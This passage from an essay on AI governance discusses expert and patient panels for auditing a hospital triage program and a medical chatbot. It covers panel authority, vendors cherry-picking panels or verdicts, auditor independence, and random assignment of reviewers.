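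A panel could include such people as well. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend including each type of stakeholder connected to the claim under audit, especially where the same failure would affect people differently. They also recommend having the necessary expertise available before anyone makes the main decisions about the audit. On a panel for the triage program, patients might defer to doctors even about what it is like to wait, so the chair should collect everyone's views separately before the discussion.

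Mixed panels may still have no influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory. Most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make key design decisions. Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors revealed a tension between the desire to empower participants and limited time and money.

Binding authority would prevent an organisation from ignoring its panel. Gren and Dobslaw's framework gives domain experts the final say on whether answers are correct, which is reasonable for factual questions within their field. But if doctors also had the final say on how long patients may wait, they would gain power without becoming more accountable, because patients could neither choose nor replace them.

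A hospital could instead let its panel suspend a program but not permanently approve one. To restart the program, the hospital's board would have to give its reasons publicly. This would let experts act quickly on a danger they recognised and leave longer-term decisions to people the public can hold responsible.

### When a company chooses its own panel

None of these measures works well if the company under assessment chooses the panel. Suppose 30 per cent of qualified doctors would approve a chatbot and the rest would reject it. A randomly chosen panel of five would have a majority for approval about 16 per cent of the time. A company that knew the doctors' views could guarantee approval by choosing five supporters, all of whom could be honest, well known and excellent at their jobs.

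The company would not even need to know their views. If it commissioned four random panels and published only the most favourable result, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of being able to announce that a panel had approved the chatbot. Someone who read only the announcement could not tell that the other verdicts had been withheld. The company should therefore have to register every panel before it starts work and publish all the verdicts.

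Money creates a similar problem over time. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If an agency refused to give a package the highest rating, the bank could go to a competitor. Scholl expects AI developers to similarly choose auditors who are fast and cheap.

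Owotogbe and colleagues define an auditor as independent if it can reach its conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. An expert panel is exposed to this pressure if its members hope for more work. Doctors on a company's panel may well not meet this definition, even if they have never worked for the company and have no wish to please it.

Assigning reviewers at random would stop companies from picking those likely to give a favourable verdict, and proposals in California to assign auditors have a similar aim. Scholl points out that auditors who can't win clients by being better have less reason to improve their methods. This drawback is probably small for panels of domain experts, since a hospital mainly needs competent doctors who don't owe their place on the panel to the vendor. A public body could draw them at random from a register of people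 who had passed a test on systems with known faults, and pay them from a levy on all vendors.

Random selection from a register of doctors would make the panel fairer to the company's critics, but the panel would still represent only doctors. For it to represent patients too, the public body would need to recruit them separately and pay them, so that those who can't afford to lose a day's wages could take part.

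### Accuracy and the right to a say

If an automated check could find every error that doctors would find in the triage program, and more, there would be little reason for doctors to review the program's rankings. Doctors would still have a claim to be heard about how the program changed their work, and a strong claim to refuse liability for decisions they could not check. Patients would keep their right to object to an unfair queue, because that right does not depend on judging symptoms better than a machine.

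The case for including domain experts depends mainly on their accuracy, and only to a limited extent on a right to a say. It is as strong as the evidence that they recognise and correct errors others would miss, and calling the arrangement democratic does not make up for weak evidence. Giving professionals a role spreads influence beyond the people who build AI, but the oversight is democratic only if the people a system affects, or officials who answer to them, can change the system or stop its use.

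For the triage program, this suggests dividing the decision. Doctors and statisticians can estimate how many people would come to harm under each setting, and patients can explain what the extra waiting would mean for them. A health board that answers to the public should then choose the setting.
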